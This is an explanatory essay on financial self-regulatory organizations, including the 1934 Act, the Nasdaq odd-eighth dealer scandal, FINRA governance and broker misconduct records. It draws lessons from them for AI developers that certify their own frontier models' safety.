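# What financial self-regulatory organizations reveal about AI lab self-certification

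## What self-certification is and how financial self-regulation works

Self-certification is a firm's formal statement that its product or conduct meets a standard. Others accept the statement without first approving the product or conduct. An American futures exchange, which runs a market in contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, can certify that a new contract complies with the law and then open trading in it. An AI company does something similar when it announces that an advanced model it trained has passed the company's own safety tests and puts the model on sale. Finance has a much longer record than AI. Since 1934, US securities law has relied on private bodies that write rules for their members and punish those who break them, so economists have had time to study the results.

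### Four arrangements under one name

People use "self-regulation" for arrangements that give the government very different powers. The loosest is a voluntary promise, in which a company says publicly what it will do, files nothing, and answers mainly to its customers and the press if it changes its mind.

When a firm self-certifies to an agency, it submits its statement to a public body. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees stocks and bonds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. The SEC's *Proposed Rule Changes of Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2008) lists three ways in which certain exchange rules that concern both agencies can take effect. The exchange can file a written certification with the CFTC, the CFTC can decide that the change needs no review, or the CFTC can approve it. The government judges the rule before it takes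 effect only when the CFTC approves it.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for the firms that fund it. In the United States, a government agency supervises the SRO and can approve, change or overrule what it does, an arrangement known as supervised self-regulation. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO for securities brokers, which works under the SEC. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, lists the key features as mandatory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency with power to direct or veto. A member that loses a case before the SRO can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

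Under direct licensing, the government decides whether a product may go on sale. If the agency is too short of staff to review a product, that product stays off the market, whereas under self-certification it would already be on sale.

Real institutions mix these forms. A futures exchange acts as an SRO when it regulates the traders who use it, and as a self-certifying firm when it lists a contract of its own.

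### From the 1934 Act to compulsory membership

New York brokers formed their first organized market in 1792 and wrote their own rules for more than a century with little interference. The crash of 1929 discredited them. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, President Hoover asked the New York Stock Exchange to outlaw stock pools, in which traders acted together to move a price, and the exchange refused. Still, few in Congress wanted officials to supervise trading day by day. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to register with the SEC and to enforce both their own rules and federal law under the SEC's oversight.

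The 1934 Act did not cover brokers who traded over the counter, meaning directly with one another and with customers rather than on an exchange. *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (Peirce, 2015) describes how that gap was closed. The industry drew up a code of fair competition, which became legally binding when President Roosevelt approved it, but the Supreme Court soon struck down the statute that authorized it. The SEC and industry leaders then persuaded Congress to pass the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of brokers register with the SEC if their rules guarded against fraud, provided for disciplining members and gave members fair representation. An association needed the SEC's approval to admit a broker whom another association or an exchange had expelled for breaking its rules (Maloney Act, 1938). The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which later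 became FINRA, registered in 1939.

Cost was a large part of the argument for self-regulation. The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* recounts that Congress expected purely governmental regulation to require many more SEC branch offices, much more public money and a rigid code of business conduct. Brokers also knew their trade better than officials did, and could hold one another to ethical standards stricter than the law. The SEC acknowledged in the same document that a body that serves its members' commercial interests while policing them has a built-in conflict of interest.

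William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, said the exchanges would lead and the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", hoping never to use it. A Cato Institute essay on AI regulation quotes the passage.

In the autumn of 1937 Douglas began pressing the New York exchange to change its governance. Specialists and floor traders, who dealt largely with each other, owned half of the exchange's memberships but held two-thirds of the places on its board. In January 1938 he told a Wall Street audience that the SEC would regulate the market with or without an agreement. Two weeks later the SEC imposed its first unilateral rule for the market, on short selling (the sale of borrowed shares), according to the SEC Historical Society's *William O. Douglas and the Growing Power of the SEC*. In March the exchange expelled Richard Whitney,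 a prominent member, for embezzling its funds, and within hours it adopted a new constitution with a smaller board, professional staff and a full-time paid chief. That autumn Douglas obtained better audits and new capital requirements by threatening to bar firms from acting both as brokers for customers and as dealers for themselves.

Even then, the threat did not get the exchange to act against the other members involved in the Whitney affair. In a draft statement of December 1938, reproduced by the SEC Historical Society, SEC staff wrote that the right balance would not exist until the rules applied "to the little fellow and the big shot alike." After trouble at another exchange, the Special Study, a large SEC inquiry of 1961 to 1963, took a similar view that SROs tend to protect their members and that their regulatory work falters when the SEC does not push them.

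Congress responded by strengthening the SEC while keeping the private bodies. The amendments of 1975 required SEC approval for SRO rules and gave the SEC clear authority to rewrite them. Congress took longer to require membership. In the early 1960s the SEC had recommended requiring every over-the-counter broker to join the NASD, but Congress instead let the SEC supervise non-members itself. By 1983 SEC staff were inspecting 600 non-member firms. Peirce reports that the SEC concluded the program was a poor use of its resources and that fixing its weaknesses would take more money. Congress agreed, and Public Law 98-38 (1983) made it unlawful for most brokers to trade unless they belonged to a registered association or dealt only on an exchange of which they were members.

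Membership in the organization was once voluntary but became a requirement for working as a broker. Expulsion could then end a broker's business, which is one reason courts ask how much control the government really has over a private regulator.

### Safety frameworks as self-grading

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. For each capability, the framework sets a capability threshold, the level at which the developer will add stronger safeguards or stop. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed much the same sequence early on: assess the model's risks, bring in outside experts, and use the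 results to decide whether to release the model freely, with safeguards, or not at all.

This counts as self-grading because one company sets the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the scores and decides whether to release the model. Outsiders may take part, often at the company's invitation. Developers in the United States don't need a license to release a model, although the government has intervened after a release. Thomas writes that when Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, then lifted them after informal negotiations. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, thought in 2023 that voluntary certification would probably be insufficient without either a public authority able to punish violations or a licensing system.

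### When a false pass pays

A false pass is a certificate or passing grade given to something that does not meet the standard. Suppose a firm knows that its product falls short. Certifying it anyway brings a gain *g*. Someone catches the firm with probability *p*, and being caught costs it a penalty *F*. For a firm that cares only about money, the false pass pays when

*g* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose a firm gains 10 by lying, has a 5 percent chance of being caught, and faces a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so lying leaves the firm 5 ahead on average. To remove the temptation, a regulator has to raise the chance of detection above 10 percent or the penalty above 200. Raising the penalty often won't work, because a firm worth 100 cannot pay 200. The regulator then has to raise the chance of detection, which depends on how many certificates inspectors examine and how often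 they find the fault in a bad product. If they examine half of all certificates but find the fault in only one bad product out of ten, the chance of detection is still 5 percent.

Delay weakens the penalty further. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a fine of 100 due in five years is equivalent to a fine of about 62 today, and the executive who signed the certificate may have left by then. The inequality also assumes that the firm knows whether its certificate is true. A developer whose test is too easy can issue a false pass in good faith, and a larger fine will do little to prevent this unless it pushes the company to test more carefully.

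### What a member-owned regulator chooses

In finance, the regulated firms' own organization often sets *p*. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) worked out how such an organization would set it if its aim were its members' welfare.

A customer gives money to an agent, such as a broker, to invest. Only the agent sees whether the investment turns out well or badly, so after a good result he can report a bad one and keep the difference. To guard against this, the customer can promise the agent a success fee large enough to make honesty worthwhile, or she can rely on an investigator who checks some of the reported failures and punishes lies. The penalty is limited because agents start with no wealth of their own and can't be made to pay more than they have.

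The two defenses substitute for each other, and the numbers that Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, chose for a test of the model show how. A good investment yields 200 and a bad one 20; one in four is good. A lying agent therefore keeps 180 if nobody investigates, and nothing if somebody does. An honest agent keeps his fee for certain. He stays honest if the fee is worth at least as much to him as the gamble:

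*u*(fee) ≥ (1 − *p*) × *u*(180),

where *u* measures how much he values money and *p* is the chance that a reported failure leads to an investigation. The agents in this version dislike risk, and their *u* rises with the square root of the sum, so the smallest sufficient fee is (1 − *p*)² × 180. Customers differ in what they could earn elsewhere, from 5 to 105, and each one invests only if the agent offers more. The SRO pays 10 for an investigation and passes the cost on to customers. Without any government, three levels of enforcement then give these results:

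| Reported failures investigated | Fee needed for honesty | Customer's expected return | Customers who invest | Members' total payoff | Customers' total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 20 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 42 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 55 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

Members do best when the enforcement level is 32 percent, and customers do best when it is 67 percent. With no enforcement, the fee takes almost all of the customers' gain and most of them stay away, which also hurts members. Strict enforcement attracts many customers, but each pays little. The SRO chooses the level in between at which the fee and the number of customers together earn its members the most.

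Competition among the agents can't drive the fee below the amount that keeps an agent honest, because no customer can safely offer less. The SRO's enforcement policy sets that amount for everyone, so the members never have to agree on a price. An earlier version, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), showed that if agents are indifferent to risk, controlling enforcement is equivalent to having a monopoly. It also found that an SRO might investigate less when investigations become cheaper, and that it becomes stricter when customers have better alternatives for their money.

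In the model, the SRO keeps up some enforcement because the people who get cheated are customers, who can leave. But a person harmed by someone else's misuse of an AI model may never have been a customer, and so could not take their business elsewhere.

### How the threat of government changes the choice

The next step is to add a government that wants what is best for customers. It sees how much the SRO investigates and then decides whether to investigate further. Each government investigation costs 40, compared with 10 for the SRO, because the government knows the industry less well. Customers bear this cost too. The table below follows the main version of the experiment. The first number in each cell is the members' payoff and the second is the customers'.

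| | Government adds none | Government adds 32% | Government adds 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRO investigates none | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| SRO investigates 32% | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| SRO investigates 67% | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

The SRO has to anticipate the government's response. If the SRO investigates nothing, the government does best for customers by investigating 67 percent, and members get 8. If the SRO keeps to its earlier choice of 32 percent, the government adds another 32 and members get 10. If the SRO investigates 67 percent, the government has no reason to add anything, and members get 11. So the SRO chooses 67 percent. Its members get less than the 17 they would get if left alone, and customers get 13 instead of 7. DeMarzo and colleagues state the general result that the SRO enforces just enough to pre-empt the government.

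This is Douglas's shotgun in algebraic form. The threat works only if the government wants more enforcement than the SRO would choose alone and can carry out the extra investigations. The SEC gave up its own program of direct broker supervision in 1983. It kept its authority over the NASD, but the threat is weaker than the one in the table if a private regulator doubts that the agency has the staff to step in.

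SRO enforcement can also displace other kinds of discipline. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) find that when customers can punish an agent through his reputation, the threat of SRO investigations can crowd out that penalty and leave customers worse off and agents better off.

### The theory in the laboratory

Van Koten and Ortmann had people play the two regulators in seven sessions in Prague in December 2011. Half of the 168 participants played the SRO and half the government, keeping the same role for ten rounds while their partners changed. The instructions described the choices and payoffs in neutral language, without mentioning regulators or fraud. The SRO player moved first, and the government player saw that move before responding. The experimenters calculated what customers and brokers would do and built that into the payoffs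 instead of recruiting people to play them.

In the early rounds, fewer than half of the pairs typically played as the theory predicts. By the last few rounds, 50 to 60 percent did, compared with the 11 percent expected from random choice. Government players found their best reply more than 90 percent of the time in the last two rounds. The SRO players had to foresee that reply and did worse, though they improved.

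The experimenters' conclusion that the predictions held is fair for the main version, but the support is narrower than the overall figures suggest. In one variant, where half of all investments succeed, offering only three levels of enforcement changed the predicted outcome to one in which both sides investigate a little and the SRO does not pre-empt the government. Pairs in that variant reached the predicted outcome sooner than the others, which may show that they understood the game but is not evidence of pre-emption. All the participants could also see the payoffs, whereas a real SRO has to guess how much the agency cares and what it can afford.

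They also knew what the other side had done, at least when they moved second. Van Koten (2018) removed that knowledge in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*. If the SRO announces a strict policy and the government can learn only later whether it carried the policy out, the SRO gains by doing less than it announced. The government expects this, so the good outcome is no longer an equilibrium. In the new equilibrium, the SRO investigates nothing and the government does all the investigating at a higher cost, which gives members 8 and customers 6 instead of 11 and 13. In nine sessions with 216 participants choosing simultaneously, 75 to 85 percent of pairs reached this outcome in the last rounds. Van Koten's modest remedy is for someone to verify that the SRO does what it announced and penalize it if it does not.

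A safety framework is the same kind of announcement. Anyone can read it as soon as the company publishes it, but it is much harder for outsiders to see whether the company ran the tests as described and acted on the results.

### Five questions for any self-certification

How far to trust a self-certified product, whether a futures contract or an AI model, depends on the answers to five questions.

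1. Who writes the standard? A firm that writes its own can set the bar where its product already stands, and then it never has to lie.
2. Who grades the product against it? The grader may be the firm's staff, a body funded by its peers, an auditor on its payroll or a public agency. What matters is what the grader stands to lose by failing the product.
3. What independent evidence exists? A customer's complaint or a repeat of the test by someone else can expose a false pass. A document that reaches the inspector only through the firm is much weaker evidence. Most of the chance of detection, *p*, comes from here.
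4. How soon does a false pass come to light? A missing payment shows up within days. An underestimated risk of a rare disaster may stay hidden until the disaster happens.
5. What happens then? Someone must have the power to act, and the penalty must be large enough to outweigh the gain at the actual odds of being caught. In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues a power that the government never uses can be enough, provided the firms believe that it would.

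## The Nasdaq dealer scandal of 1994 to 1996 and who sits on a self-regulator's board

The NASD, the brokers' self-regulator that later became FINRA, once owned the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq opened in 1971, and by the mid-1990s it was the second largest stock market in the United States, with nearly 6,000 stocks. Nasdaq dealer firms also filled many of the NASD committees that drafted the market's trading rules and decided whom to punish. In 1994 two economists noticed something odd in the prices those dealers quoted. A later government inquiry produced an unusually full record of what a self-regulator knew about its members and when.

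### How dealers earned the spread

A Nasdaq dealer, or market maker, posts two prices for a stock: a bid, at which it will buy, and a higher ask, at which it will sell. The gap between them, the spread, is part of what the dealer earns for standing ready to trade. The average stock had eleven dealers, and what mattered to an investor was the best bid and the best ask among them. The SEC's 1996 report on the NASD gives an example with three dealers:

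| | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer A | $20 | $20¾ | $¾ |
| Dealer B | $20¼ | $21 | $¾ |
| Dealer C | $20½ | $21¼ | $¾ |
| Best price on offer | $20½ (from C) | $20¾ (from A) | $¼ |

An investor who bought 1,000 shares at the best ask and immediately sold them at the best bid would lose $250. Most Nasdaq prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so a dealer could have cut that loss to $125 by bidding $20⅝, an odd eighth. If every dealer quotes only even eighths, the best bid and the best ask are both multiples of 25 cents, so the gap between them is at least 25 cents.

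A dealer had little reason to post a better price than its competitors. Many dealers paid brokers a few cents a share to send them customers' orders, then filled those orders themselves at the best price on the screen, whoever had posted it. Posting a better price therefore won a dealer few extra orders and reduced what every dealer in the stock earned, including the one who posted it.

### Did the pattern prove collusion?

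Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found that odd-eighth quotes hardly ever appeared in 70 of them, including Apple Computer and Lotus Development. They tested whether traders were using round prices to bargain more quickly, but neither this nor the amount of trading nor the other usual influences on spreads explained the pattern. That left the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

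Newspapers reported the study on May 26 and 27, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began quoting in odd eighths on May 27, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. In Apple and Microsoft, for which the paper has each dealer's quotes, virtually all the dealers switched together. Dealers faced pressure from the NASD as well as the press. At a May 24 meeting at the investment bank Bear Stearns, a senior NASD executive had urged them to narrow their spreads.

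Other economists thought the pattern could arise without collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek, 1996) pointed to preference trading, the practice of sending orders to a chosen dealer regardless of who quotes the best price. In Godek's data, stocks' economic characteristics explained which ones lacked odd eighths, and the pattern was stable over time. This is a serious rival explanation because preference trading left a lone dealer with little to gain from quoting a better price. However, it explains sudden changes less well. *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) followed 67 stocks whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped. The switch often took no more than a day and came with dramatic changes in spreads, though the cost of dealing in a stock rarely changes that much overnight.

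Some of the researchers had a stake in the answer. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) disclosed that the plaintiffs suing the dealers had retained Barclay as a consultant. The NASD also commissioned studies, and one contract let it stop publication by paying $1,000. According to an internal memo, the NASD wanted this option because poor results might bring bad publicity.

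The SEC had evidence that the economists lacked. It opened a formal inquiry in autumn 1994, reviewed thousands of hours of taped calls from dealers' trading desks and took testimony from traders. They described a convention that a dealer whose own spread in a stock was ¾ of a dollar or more was supposed to quote that stock only in even eighths. The SEC calculated that dealers had followed the convention in more than 80 percent of the domestic stocks in Nasdaq's National Market before May 1994. Traders who broke it got harassing calls, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them. One trader said the calls had worked on him when he was young because he "wanted to be accepted."

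The calls count against the innocent explanation. If preference trading had left dealers no reason to narrow spreads, nobody would have needed to telephone the ones who did. The dealers' quotes on Instinet, a private and anonymous trading system whose prices the public did not see, also count against it. There they quoted the same stocks in odd and even eighths almost equally often, and about 85 percent of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. Better prices on Instinet did not reduce what they earned from the public.

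None of this shows that the dealers explicitly agreed on a price. The Justice Department's separate investigation found no evidence of an express agreement among all of them, and the SEC's findings were consistent with that. The SEC maintained that the convention suppressed competition and harmed investors whether or not it had begun as a conspiracy.

### What the NASD knew

The NASD heard about the convention four years before newspapers reported it. In August 1989 the New York Stock Exchange wrote to a company listed on Nasdaq, urging it to move because Nasdaq's spreads were wider than the exchange's. The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the letter on June 27, 1990, with staff from the general counsel's office and the market surveillance department present. One member called the convention an "ethic." Two others said a dealer who narrowed a spread could expect phone calls asking why.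 The committee concluded that the convention was an internal matter for a traders' trade association, and the NASD did nothing more about it.

In 1992 a senior NASD executive studied the question again. In a memo dated June 30, he described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure, and recommended that the NASD protect dealers who competed on price from harassment by other dealers. The NASD's top managers received the memo but did not investigate. When *Forbes* wrote about the telephone calls in August 1993, he told the managers he believed that part of the article. The NASD responded to Christie and Schultz's study the following year with public denials and research meant to discredit it.

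The SEC's explanation is partly that the NASD owned Nasdaq, so its managers saw wide spreads mainly as a reason companies might move to the New York exchange and gave less thought to whether members were breaking the law. They urged dealers to narrow their spreads, and they relied on a rule that capped each dealer's spread at 125 percent of the average of the three narrowest in that stock. The cap may have made matters worse, because a dealer who narrowed its spread could tighten the limit on everyone else, which gave the others another reason to complain.

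### How dealers influenced discipline

The NASD's bylaws guaranteed its member firms a majority on the board, and committees below the board did much of the work. In November 1994 the NASD appointed a review panel led by Warren Rudman, a former US senator. The panel reported that the board was badly placed to control Nasdaq and that the Trading Committee, which mainly represented dealers, had taken on that role. In each district, a committee of members decided whether the staff could bring a disciplinary case, then judged the case. It also ruled on applications to join the NASD.

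Dealers used this machinery against a group of smaller rivals. Nasdaq's Small Order Execution System filled small orders automatically at the best posted price, and some firms traded through it so actively that dealers complained repeatedly. The NASD listed a telephone number for reporting violations of the system's rules and sent examiners on special sweeps. The New York district committee encouraged restrictions on applicants who seemed likely to use the system heavily, although the NASD's rules did not allow such restrictions. The SEC objected to the imbalance in the NASD's enforcement but took no view on whether particular cases against these firms had merit.

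The NASD was much slower to act when dealers were the suspects. Its rules required a dealer to trade at the price it had posted, but the NASD enforced this only if the injured party filed a written complaint. The case could take months and end in a letter of caution or a small fine, and the complainant never got the trade. In 1994 firms that used the small-order system filed several thousand such complaints, and the review committee dismissed the large majority for reasons inconsistent with the rule. The NASD treated late trade reporting similarly. Dealers reported at least 3.6 percent of Nasdaq trades late between February and December 1994, compared with 0.09 percent on the New York Stock Exchange. The NASD could have seen much of this in data it already held, but it had brought very few cases.

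In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, a regulator run for its members enforces less than customers would want. The members in that model are all alike, but the NASD's members differed, and the best-organized group got lenient treatment for itself and strict treatment for its competitors.

### The remedy

In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD and ordered it to carry out reforms. The NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings. Some of the reforms completed changes that the Rudman panel had proposed the year before. The NASD became a parent company with two subsidiaries, one to regulate brokers and one to run Nasdaq. People from outside the industry got a majority on the parent's board and half the seats on each subsidiary's.

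The district committees also lost their power to block a case before it started. Professional hearing officers began running disciplinary hearings, although industry members kept the majority on each panel. A new internal audit staff reported directly to the board and could open its own inquiries. The NASD promised a time-stamped record of every order from receipt to execution, and it committed $100 million over five years to surveillance, examinations and enforcement. It also agreed to handle complaints about dealers who failed to honor their quotes during the trading day, while the customer could still get the trade.

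The SEC accepted some of the blame, acknowledging that it too was responsible for watching the market. In 1995 it proposed new order-handling rules, which took effect in 1997. A dealer holding a customer's order at a better price than its own quote now had to display that order to everyone, so customers who knew nothing of the dealers' convention could set the best price on Nasdaq. Dealers who posted better prices on private systems such as Instinet also had to show those prices to the public.

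Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) tested whether anonymity affected quoting under the new rules. They reasoned that dealers could punish a rival only if they could see who had posted the better price, so quotes posted anonymously through electronic networks should use the in-between prices more often than quotes carrying a dealer's name. The data matched that prediction. The study did not measure how much investors saved, but it suggests that the rules lowered trading costs by letting people compete without exposing themselves to retaliation, and that some of the old habits among named dealers had outlived the NASD's reorganization. Simaan and colleagues thought dealers were still engaging in anticompetitive practices at the time.

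### FINRA's request for an industry majority

The NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. On July 30, 2007, it combined with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA, with a board that "balanced public and industry representation," according to a notice published by the SEC (2009). FINRA now assigns 12 seats to public governors, who have no material business tie to the industry, 10 to industry governors and one to its chief executive. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), while the board appoints the public ones. Although public governors hold a majority, the board's chair since 2025 has been Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial. His fellow governors chose him again in June, FINRA (2026) reported.

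On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it replace the public majority on its board with an industry majority. Under the proposal, described in Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), the board would have 13 to 20 members, and industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. Public governors would make up 41.7 to 47.4 percent of the board, not counting the chief executive. Industry could also hold the majority on the committees for executive functions, finance, nominations and regulatory policy, while the Audit Committee would stay mostly public. Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six. Because the public seats date from the 1996 order, FINRA is applying separately for relief from that part of it.

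FINRA's main reason is that circumstances have changed. It no longer owns Nasdaq, so it no longer faces the conflict between running a market and policing it. Professional staff now decide which enforcement cases to bring, and FINRA describes its adjudication as independent of its members. It also expects a smaller board to work more efficiently, draw on more industry expertise and take better account of the views of firms of different sizes.

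The point about Nasdaq is sound, but it answers only the commercial part of what the SEC found in 1996, the worry about losing listings to New York. The SEC also found that members judged their competitors and decided who could join, which they could have done even at a regulator that owned no market. On that problem, FINRA's case depends on the independence of its staff.

Lawyers who represent investors against brokers already thought the industry had too much influence over FINRA. In *FINRA Governance Review*, a report for the investor lawyers' association PIABA, Stoltmann and Edwards argued that FINRA's structure gives the industry substantial control despite its public governors. PIABA's *Only Legislative Action Will Fix FINRA's Systematic Problems* (April 2026) accused FINRA of neglecting investor protection for years, during which public governors held a majority on its board. From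 the other side, Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, objected that FINRA was no longer a self-regulator in any real sense. Burton (2017), in *Reforming FINRA*, called it "largely unaccountable to the industry or to the public." An industry majority on the board would make FINRA somewhat more accountable to the industry but no more accountable to the public.

### What seats on a board can change

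The order of events gives some reason to doubt that the board mattered most. Spreads in the best-known stocks narrowed in May 1994, within days of the newspaper reports. Enforcement then increased. From 1991 to 1994, the NASD brought six formal cases over dishonored quotes against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the largest in the industry. In 1995 it brought 13, an increase the SEC attributed to the NASD learning of the SEC's concerns. The board didn't have a public majority until 1996. Because the SEC reformed the board, the disciplinary process, the surveillance budget and the trading rules at around the same time, nobody can say how much of any later improvement came from the board.

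Public governors also can't act on problems they don't know about. The 1992 memo went to the NASD's executives, and a board of outsiders might never have seen it. The convention became public because economists independent of the NASD had access to Nasdaq's quotes. The internal auditors and the order-by-order record were meant to give the board and its staff similar information from inside, and both would be useful whoever held the majority.

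Votes do matter for decisions that members would otherwise make in their own favor. In the 1990s these included vetoing a case, holding up a competitor's application and rewriting the rules of the small-order system. FINRA's present safeguards mostly protect individual cases from such interference. They protect less well against a board that underfunds surveillance or sets the wrong priorities. The NASD's checks on late trade reports failed in much this way, with examiners comparing small samples of hand-stamped order tickets with the reported times. Under the 2026 proposal, industry governors could hold the majority on the committees that deal with FINRA's finances and regulatory policy, and on the one that nominates candidates for the public seats.

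## FINRA and broker misconduct: what the data show

Investors mostly encounter FINRA through the brokers it registers and the arbitrations it runs. This work has produced public records on more than a million brokers. Economists have used them to measure how often brokers mistreat customers, how many do it again, and where they go when they leave a firm.

### What FINRA does day to day

With few exceptions, people who trade securities for customers in the United States must register with FINRA and pass qualifying exams. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) reports that about 644,000 people were on FINRA's register in 2015, at some 4,200 firms. The largest firm had more than 30,000 registered people, while a typical firm had about ten.

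*Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) reports that FINRA examines more than half of its firms in a typical year and bars, suspends or fines hundreds of firms and individuals. FINRA works mainly through the firms, which must supervise their brokers and can face punishment if they don't. The heaviest penalty for individuals is a bar from the industry. *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* (Tierney, 2024) found that FINRA had prioritized bars in cases of overt dishonesty and harm to investors.

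FINRA also runs the arbitration system, where customers can bring claims against brokers at much lower cost than in court. Customers and firms filed 2,893 new cases in 2021. The outcomes usually appear on BrokerCheck, a free public website that lists each broker's jobs, licenses, customer complaints, criminal convictions and penalties. BrokerCheck is meant to let customers and employers do some of the policing by avoiding brokers with bad records.

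### How often brokers offend, and who hires them afterwards

Egan and colleagues used BrokerCheck records for about 1.2 million people who were registered with FINRA at some point between 2005 and 2015. BrokerCheck has 23 categories of disclosure, some of which, such as personal bankruptcy, are weak evidence of how a broker treats customers. The researchers counted six as misconduct: settled customer disputes, awards or judgments for the customer, final regulatory actions, criminal convictions, civil judgments, and departures from a firm after allegations. They excluded complaints that were pending, withdrawn or denied.

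In an average year, 0.6 percent of brokers received a new misconduct disclosure, and about 7 percent had at least one on their record. The median payment to a customer was $40,000 and the mean was $550,000, so most of these cases were probably more than clerical mistakes.

Some honest brokers will be unlucky with a customer, so the researchers checked whether bad luck could explain the pattern. They observed brokers for an average of 3.6 more years after a first disclosure. If everyone ran the same 0.6 percent risk each year, the share who got a second one would be

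1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 ≈ 2%.

The actual share was 27 percent among brokers then registered, and about a third in the 2019 journal version. Brokers with a record were five times as likely as the average broker to offend in a given year, even when the researchers compared them with colleagues in the same firm, county and year. The risk was highest in the first year after an offense, at about 11 percent, and was still 1.5 percent nine years later.

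A settled dispute doesn't prove wrongdoing, since a firm may settle to avoid the cost of contesting the claim. But Egan and colleagues found similar results when they counted only clearer cases of dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorized trading.

Employers reacted strongly to misconduct, though other employers undid part of the punishment. The table shows where brokers were a year later.

| One year later | Brokers with new misconduct | Other brokers |
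|---|---|---|
| Still at the same firm | 52% | 81% |
| At another firm in the industry | 21% | 10% |
| Out of the industry | 27% | 9% |

Of the offenders who lost or left their jobs, 44 percent found another in the industry within a year, close to the 52 percent rate for others who lost or left theirs. Their new firms tended to pay less and to employ more people with misconduct records. Firms with many such employees were less likely to dismiss someone for a new offense. At Oppenheimer & Co., nearly one broker in five had a misconduct record in 2015, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

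Firms may keep offenders partly because they gain little financially from dismissing them. A broker who has just offended is about 10 percentage points more likely to offend the next year, which adds an expected cost of $55,000 at an average settlement of $550,000. The offenders whom firms kept brought in about $52,000 a year more than those who left. Egan and colleagues call this calculation extremely simple, but it suggests that a firm considering only its own finances could reasonably either keep or dismiss an offender. It leaves out customers' losses that nobody detects or repays.

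Customers could avoid these brokers by looking them up, but many don't know that the records exist. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary households, and in counties with more retired people and fewer college graduates. The pattern also appeared in cases that a firm or regulator had started, so differences in how readily customers complain can't account for all of it.

FINRA suspended or barred roughly 700 people in 2015. At the average rate of misconduct disclosures, about 3,900 of the brokers registered at the time would have acquired one that year. Many of those cases wouldn't justify a suspension, but the gap shows how much FINRA leaves to employers and customers.

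### Deleting complaints from the record

BrokerCheck can only warn customers about what it contains. Brokers can ask arbitrators to delete a complaint, a process known as expungement. FINRA's rules allow this if the claim was factually impossible or clearly wrong, if the broker wasn't involved, or if the information is false. Having such a process makes sense because BrokerCheck publishes many complaints that nobody has verified, and a customer can name the wrong broker.

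*Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) covers 6,660 expungement requests that brokers filed between 2007 and 2016, equivalent to about 12 percent of the misconduct allegations that customers and firms made in that period. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits, although FINRA had described expungement as an exceptional remedy.

One likely reason for the high success rate is that arbitrators often heard only one side. Someone opposed the request in 28 percent of the successful cases and 75 percent of the unsuccessful ones. In most of the successful cases the parties had already settled, and a customer who has been paid has little reason to return to argue about the broker's record. The average settlement exceeded $200,000 in every year among cases where the researchers could find an amount above zero, but they knew the amount in only about a quarter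 of cases.

A broker whose only blemish had been deleted was 2.3 percentage points more likely than a broker with a clean record to face a new allegation in any year, when the average rate was 0.7 percent. This suggests that arbitrators were not deleting only false complaints. The paper describes the rate as 3.3 times the average, but adding the two figures and dividing by 0.7 gives a little over four. Brokers whose misconduct stayed on the record had a still higher rate, so the arbitrators were distinguishing to some extent between lower-risk and higher-risk brokers, but they were also removing information that would have helped customers.

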